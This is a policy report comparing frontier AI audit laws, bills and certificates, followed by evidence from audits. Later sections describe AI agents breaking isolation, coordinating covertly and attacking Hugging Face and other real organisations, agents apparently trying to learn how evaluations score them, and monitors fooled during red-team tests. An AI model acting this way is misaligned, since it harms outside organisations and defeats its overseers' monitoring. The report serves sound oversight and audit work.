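From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a developer covered by Illinois's frontier AI safety law has substantially complied with it, and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. A developer that first qualifies after that has 90 days to hire an auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor must have access to unredacted materials and that payment can't depend on the result. The audit report must explain each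 deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted version with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers starting 1 January 2027, but don't need a framework until 2028.

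Among other things, the law requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the audit mainly tests whether the developer did what it promised. The auditor could report a framework that omits the theft of weights, because the law lists that topic. The auditor would have much less basis to object to the 90% threshold, because the law lets the developer choose its thresholds.

Cooley warns developers that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators, because it exposes gaps between policy and practice. A developer can avoid such gaps by improving its practice or by promising less in its policy. An audit is easier to pass if the developer has committed to "appropriate testing" in its framework than if it has committed to 200 hours of red teaming for each model. An auditor should therefore compare each year's framework with the previous one. The law makes this easier by requiring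 the developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips the audit faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might be cheaper than doing it. Publicity and the higher later penalties are probably better reasons to comply than the first penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

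### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act cover similar developers and similar threats, although Levi and colleagues report that New York counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves at least 100 victims. Both acts require a published framework, risk assessments and incident reports. New York, like Illinois, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Developers must publicly disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but neither state requires an independent audit or any other outside confirmation that the controls in a developer's framework exist.

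In May 2026, New York state senator Gounardes introduced a bill that would add third-party verification of developers' compliance. Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026) reproduces the bill.

Two California bills from 2025 concern the people who check AI systems, but neither would require companies to have the check done. In its 2025 text, SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers who chose to be certified would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct. That could help a company choose an auditor.

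The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the Illinois, New York and California laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models in every state. On that view, an audit required by one state could reassure customers in the other 49. A developer with $400 million in revenue would still not be covered, however much it spent on training.

### The FRONTIER Act

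A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover that developer. It defines a large developer as one that, with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. It counts the same scale of harm as Illinois does, but excludes harm from information that is already public in similar form.

The bill is unusual in checking the two questions about a framework separately. Section 4 would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer could forbid copying and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The auditor's report would have to describe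 the method and assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

Section 5 applies only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess whether their framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The assessment would include models the developer uses internally. The organisation would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report first. If the developer materially limited the organisation's access, the report would have to describe how.

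Under the bill, the verifier judges adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model could pass. If the benefits doubled, it could pass with a 1.5% chance of the same disaster. Most of the people exposed to the disaster might get little of the benefit. The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation. Each verifier would propose its own metrics and methods when it applied for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

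The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, through a rule that the credit rating agencies of 2008 did not face. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The bill is not law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. The original would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits, among other things, which could have displaced the Illinois audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, but did not release the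 full text.

Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without him, and that her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her party won majorities in both chambers in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this bill unless it passes by early January.

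*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate in which two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The third, Matt Schruers of an industry association, expected some movement and said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standard. His objection is fair for section 5 but weaker for section 4, where the developer's framework supplies the criterion.

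### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the most capable models. It mentions threats from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways. As the National Law Review summarises it, the accord has four layers:

1. The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
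2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible chain, and many banks have something like it. But the accord sets no technical test, so two auditors could examine different things and both satisfy it. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how often the audit takes place, whether anyone outside the company sees the result, or what the committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. No agency supervises the accord, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

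The signatories have given outsiders little evidence that they have put all four layers in place. OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors fit the third layer, but Altman's promise of outside access was separate from the accord. By early December, no signatory appeared to have published an account of how it meets each layer. A board committee could start by asking for one. The accord suggests that Congress might eventually require the four layers by law, and section 4 of the FRONTIER Act already contains much of the third.

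### Certificates

Schruers suggested that lawmakers borrow from standards bodies such as ISO. Under ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI, a company identifies its own risks and justifies the controls it chooses. A certification body then checks whether the company has a working process for this. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including how much their auditors must know about AI.

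A company with a high risk tolerance can earn the certificate as long as it follows its process. The auditor can object if the company ignored an obvious risk or can't justify leaving out a control, but the standard sets no maximum for the remaining risk.

HITRUST's AI security certificate is more specific, with 13 threats and up to 44 requirements. An outside assessor checks the requirements as part of a wider HITRUST assessment. The certificate lasts two years with the largest of the three assessments and one year with either of the others. A company can earn it with some deficiencies, but HITRUST sets the requirements, so the company can't pass just by committing to very little.

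The shop could apply for a certificate because its software sends requests to a model. A job board whose staff paste CVs into someone else's chatbot could not, because it runs no AI system of its own. A developer also could not get a certificate for a model that nobody has deployed. The bank's loan model would qualify, but the certificate would cover only security, so the bank could still be certified if the model unfairly rejected half its applicants.

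The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies assess themselves or bring in a third party. Virtualization Review reports that the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix comes with a 320-question questionnaire and a mapping to the EU AI Act. In the Alliance's STAR for AI programme, a company can publish its own answers at the first level, while the second level also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A customer who asks for "STAR for AI" in a contract should state the level, because otherwise the supplier can meet the clause with answers that no outsider has checked.

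### The requirements compared

The last column shows whether each check tests that a company followed its own framework or process, that its protection is good enough, or that it meets a list written by someone else.

| Instrument | Threats to document | What to show about controls | Who checks | How often | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights | Acceptable residual risk, tests against preset thresholds | Usually the provider | Before sale and after a substantial change | Good enough, mostly in the provider's own judgement |
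| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Four named risks and others on a similar scale | Risk within the signatory's own criteria | The signatory, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office reviews | Framework yearly, main model reports every six months | Kept to and good enough |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Catastrophic risks | Substantial compliance, internal controls | Independent auditor | Yearly | Kept to, plus the topics the law lists |
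| California and New York laws | Catastrophic risks | A published framework and risk assessments | No compulsory outside auditor | No audit interval | No audit |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (bill) | Catastrophic risks | Substantial compliance with the framework | Independent auditor | Yearly | Kept to |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | Catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Benefits that outweigh the risk | Licensed verifier | At least every six months | Good enough |
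| White House Accord (voluntary) | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended access | Controls that work as intended | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | Not stated | Kept to |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Risks the company identifies | A working process and justified controls | Certification body | Yearly, with renewal every three years | Kept to |
| HITRUST (voluntary) | 13 security threats | Sufficient scores on up to 44 requirements | External assessor | Every one or two years | Outside list |
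| STAR for AI (voluntary) | Threats under the AI Controls Matrix | Answers to 320 questions | The company, plus a certification body at the second level | Depends on the level | Outside list |

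## What has been found when stated controls were checked?

Few comparisons of an AI system's documented threats with its implemented controls have been published. Most of the available evidence comes from academic papers and one nonprofit's reviews of one developer. The rest comes from incidents in which a control failed badly enough that its owner had to explain the failure.

### Audits of whole systems

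Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on AI audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system work together. In November 2024 they searched six databases for documents that mention auditing near mentions of AI or machine learning. Adding 77 from their own collection brought the total to 4,259. Software removed 1,468 duplicates and retracted papers, and reviewers screened the rest, discussing any they disagreed on. They found 58 that qualified, about 2% of those screened. A search like this also picks up papers about using AI to audit something else, so that percentage isn't the share of AI audits that cover whole systems.

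At the shop, an auditor could check how the order lookup passes data to the assistant, how the employee who approves refunds uses what the assistant writes, or how the supplier's model behaves inside the shop's software. Davis and colleagues found audits of all three kinds of connection, but few that measure what can go wrong there. The audits claim to assess 33 different qualities, and technical performance is the most common, at 69% of documents. Only three qualities are specific to connections:

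| Quality | Meaning | Documents (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The connecting parts work in step, for example on matching software versions | 6 |
| Completeness | A process has all the parts it needs | 5 |
| Oversight | Someone clearly has the authority to decide, and uses it | 4 |

Some audits presented as assessments of a system measure only its model. For example, an audit of software for recognising melanoma reported model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cancers the software catches.

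The connection between a supplier's model and a customer's system gets the least attention. Only 17 documents deal with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and they usually treat supplier and customer risks separately. Suppliers and customers rarely worked together to trace faults from one to the other. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. The shop's register has an entry for a changed model but none for a withdrawn one.

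Davis and colleagues also compared the 58 documents with expectations for audits in aviation: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system where the fault concerns the whole system. The documents met the last condition because the reviewers had selected them for it. They mostly failed the other two. Nearly three quarters use an internal approach, often because only insiders can access the data and the model. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. More than half do not identify the auditor.

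These results describe the research literature better than they describe practice. Of the 58 documents, 38 propose or outline a method instead of applying an existing one. The reviewers searched academic databases, left out ISO standards and read only English documents, so they may have missed much of what companies and campaign groups do. Their search would not have found an accounting firm's confidential report. It also ended before most of the standards and laws on AI audits took effect, and before developers began to let outsiders review their risk reports.

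### Audits of ordinary systems in use

A few of the 58 documents concern systems that organisations were using, and they show that what auditors can find depends on their access. The auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, worked with the company but examined only one product because they couldn't get the access they needed to cover its other tools. At the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could check. Each problem left part of the system unexamined, and a reader told only that the system was "audited" wouldn't know which part.

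Two audits of public services come closer to testing a control. One used a scorecard to assess, among other things, whether three UK police forces had disclosed their trials of facial recognition. Outsiders can check disclosure without any inside access because they only need to see whether the information is public. The other audit examined whether social workers kept or changed their own scores of the risk to children after seeing a tool's scores. This is evidence of how human oversight operates in practice, which a policy stating that the social worker decides cannot provide.

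As Davis and colleagues describe them, none of these audits puts a full list of threats beside the controls and the test results. A published traceability matrix for an ordinary system, even one as simple as the shop's, is still hard to find. Owners have reason to keep theirs private, since attackers could look for the rows with no control and target those weaknesses.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

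METR has published five rounds of reviews of Anthropic's own assessments of risk, and they are the best public record of an outsider checking a developer's claims. Its access varied a good deal:

| Published | What METR reviewed | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other material |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | An unredacted report, other material |
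| May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February risk report | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review |
| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August risk report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |

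The first review was partly a practice exercise. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, as they reported in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the assessment. It could also judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version because it had both drafts.

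In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two versions of the next sabotage report, the February version and Anthropic's later revision (METR, 2026). This is good practice because readers can tell which criticisms apply to which version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the February version generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

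### A sound conclusion with poor evidence

Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR's May review found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would move the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people.

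METR also disputed the threat model. Anthropic's argument addressed a model that fully automates research, but a model that greatly speeds up research without replacing the researchers could contribute to the same danger. Checking the survey would not have revealed this, because the survey was evidence only about the threat Anthropic had written down.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The absence of reports is weak evidence, since a developer might not announce such a thing. But the evaluations were independent of Anthropic's survey, which is useful when the developer's own evidence is poor. The report alone did not support the conclusion, and METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report to go on.

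Anthropic planned to revise the report in response to the criticism. METR read the expected changes in advance and wrote a second review to cover them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that even with those changes, the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August and is much longer. It presents its argument on misalignment as numbered claims, much like a safety case. One claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which the first half of an audit is meant to check. The report also lists limitations, for instance that models may hide more of their abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

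The October review could do little to test any of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Reviewers working only from a report can find gaps in its argument but can't check whether a monitor was switched on. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed some wording and points of method but none of their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

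METR had far more evidence in November, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase.

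This bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to precede the danger. But a developer that recognises the warning late will also be late to strengthen its safeguards. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration already appears to have been crossed.

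The interval is too wide to settle whether progress has doubled, since a true figure of 1.3 would mean it has not and a figure of 3 would mean it did some time ago. Anthropic would need a rule for such cases. As in the refund example, it could decide in advance whether the central estimate or the upper bound counts. The upper bound makes more sense for an early warning, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning.

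Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too. This is a reasonable argument for some redactions, but a company could also use it to hide a bad result. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Unlike readers of most audit summaries, METR's readers therefore know that the public evidence is incomplete.

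### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

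METR wrote in its published reviews that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had plausibly missed its own threshold. An auditor that only wanted to please its client would be unlikely to write this. However, METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in both reviews, possibly because the rating was right. There are too few cases to tell whether METR would publish a review that rejected the rating, or whether Anthropic would allow it.

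Staffing is also a problem. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares them with the resident teams that examine large banks, and expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have them there. The November review came from a separate project that began earlier, so it isn't evidence of what the six can do.

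Reviewers with this kind of access also become targets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Tests of internal monitoring

In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving model and attacked the software. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

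METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because Anthropic can read their reasoning. That is fair, but it makes one control depend on another. The monitors protect the company as long as models write their plans where a monitor can read them. The auditor should record this dependence beside the monitors in a traceability matrix and test it separately, since a later model might plan without leaving readable traces.

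METR and Redwood Research repeated the exercise at OpenAI in October. Two people spent three weeks on the company's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and found a number of new vulnerabilities. The two results suggest that a skilled person can find weaknesses in such a system within three weeks at both of the companies where someone has published an attempt. Neither result measures how often the monitors miss real misbehaviour.

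METR also ran a wider pilot, in which several developers gave it information about the risks from their internal use of AI. The companies had no right to approve the resulting industry-level report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, though the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

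Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated. In its August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public notice of the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, a week after the attack had ended. So a second control, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, had also failed to alert it in time.

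Auditors compare the claim with the facts when they check the threat model's assumptions. The tester would try to reach an outside address and to pass a message from one agent's workspace to another's. A single attempt might not have been enough here. Hundreds of agents working together can find a route that one engineer would miss in an hour, so the owner of such a test needs a red team to attack the isolation itself. To check the monitoring, the auditor would compare network records with the list of permitted connections. Seventy thousand messages is about 58 per agent, and that much traffic ought to stand out.

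METR found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, not stealing the answers. A threat register entry such as "the model copies the answer key" would have led to controls on the answer key, but the harm fell on another company. A better entry would name the harm (an attack on an outsider during a test) and leave the motive open.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

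On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their cyber abilities. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that a malicious software package published by one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

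An evaluation partner had built the tests, so isolation was a shared control. A trial connection before the first test would have shown that it was missing. The auditor would also have asked which company had to make that check. The answer mattered especially because Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as developers normally do when they measure a model's capabilities. The tests therefore relied mainly on isolation, and the control that tests rely on most should be tested most thoroughly.

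Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records, months after the first one occurred. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search that assembled those transcripts had missed a set, which Anthropic found in August while collecting files for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The first scan was therefore another check of an incomplete population. The discovery also shows that gathering records for an audit can reveal problems before the audit begins.

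Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Despite the scan's size, this is only partly reassuring, because finding four out of four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that misses up to 53% of incidents (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The people who designed the scan also knew about those four incidents. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate much better by planting about 60 made-up incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

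### Was it the network or the model?

A misconfigured network explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them. In a letter to Congress quoted by thezvi, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later walked this back. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

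A case from the UK AI Security Institute fits the second explanation better. During the Institute's testing, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so no isolation had failed.

If the network is the only cause, the owner can correct a setting and close the ticket. If the model is also a cause, the register needs an entry for an agent that oversteps its task, with controls wherever that agent can reach something valuable. Anthropic has at least made changes on the network side. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company temporarily stopped many evaluations with internet access and now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection.

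### Two quieter failures

The August risk report also disclosed failures that led to no known attack. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic raised its past rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

For almost a year, the classifier did not cover everything it should have, which is a failure of operating effectiveness. Red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, because red teamers attack a classifier where it runs. Log analysis could have, and a quarterly check of every product's logs would have limited the gap to about three months.

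The report also describes a case that thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists as unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's documents present monitoring and restrictions as its main controls on agents inside the company. To check whether every agent is monitored, an auditor would take a list of all running agents from the computing system and look for each one in the monitor's records.

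### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

These cases don't show that developers' controls usually fail, because a control that works leaves nothing to report. Even the figures that look like failure rates don't measure how often controls fail. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The isolation was missing throughout the misconfigured tests, and the figure mostly reflects how seldom a model with an open connection did serious harm.

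Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Anthropic appears in this evidence more than any other developer, largely because it has published long risk reports and allowed METR to criticise them. A developer that didn't search transcripts or invite reviewers would have a cleaner record but might have worse controls. An auditor should therefore treat an owner's disclosures as evidence that it looks for failures, and should respond to an empty incident log by asking how incidents would be detected.

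The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security, well above audit protocols. Shared incident reports would help auditors complete threat registers but would leave out the controls that worked. Only audits can show which controls those were, and most audit reports stay with the client. Summaries of the compulsory audits in Illinois will become public from 2028. They will be far more useful if auditors state how many controls they tested as well as how many failed, because "three deviations" could mean three out of four controls or three out of four hundred.
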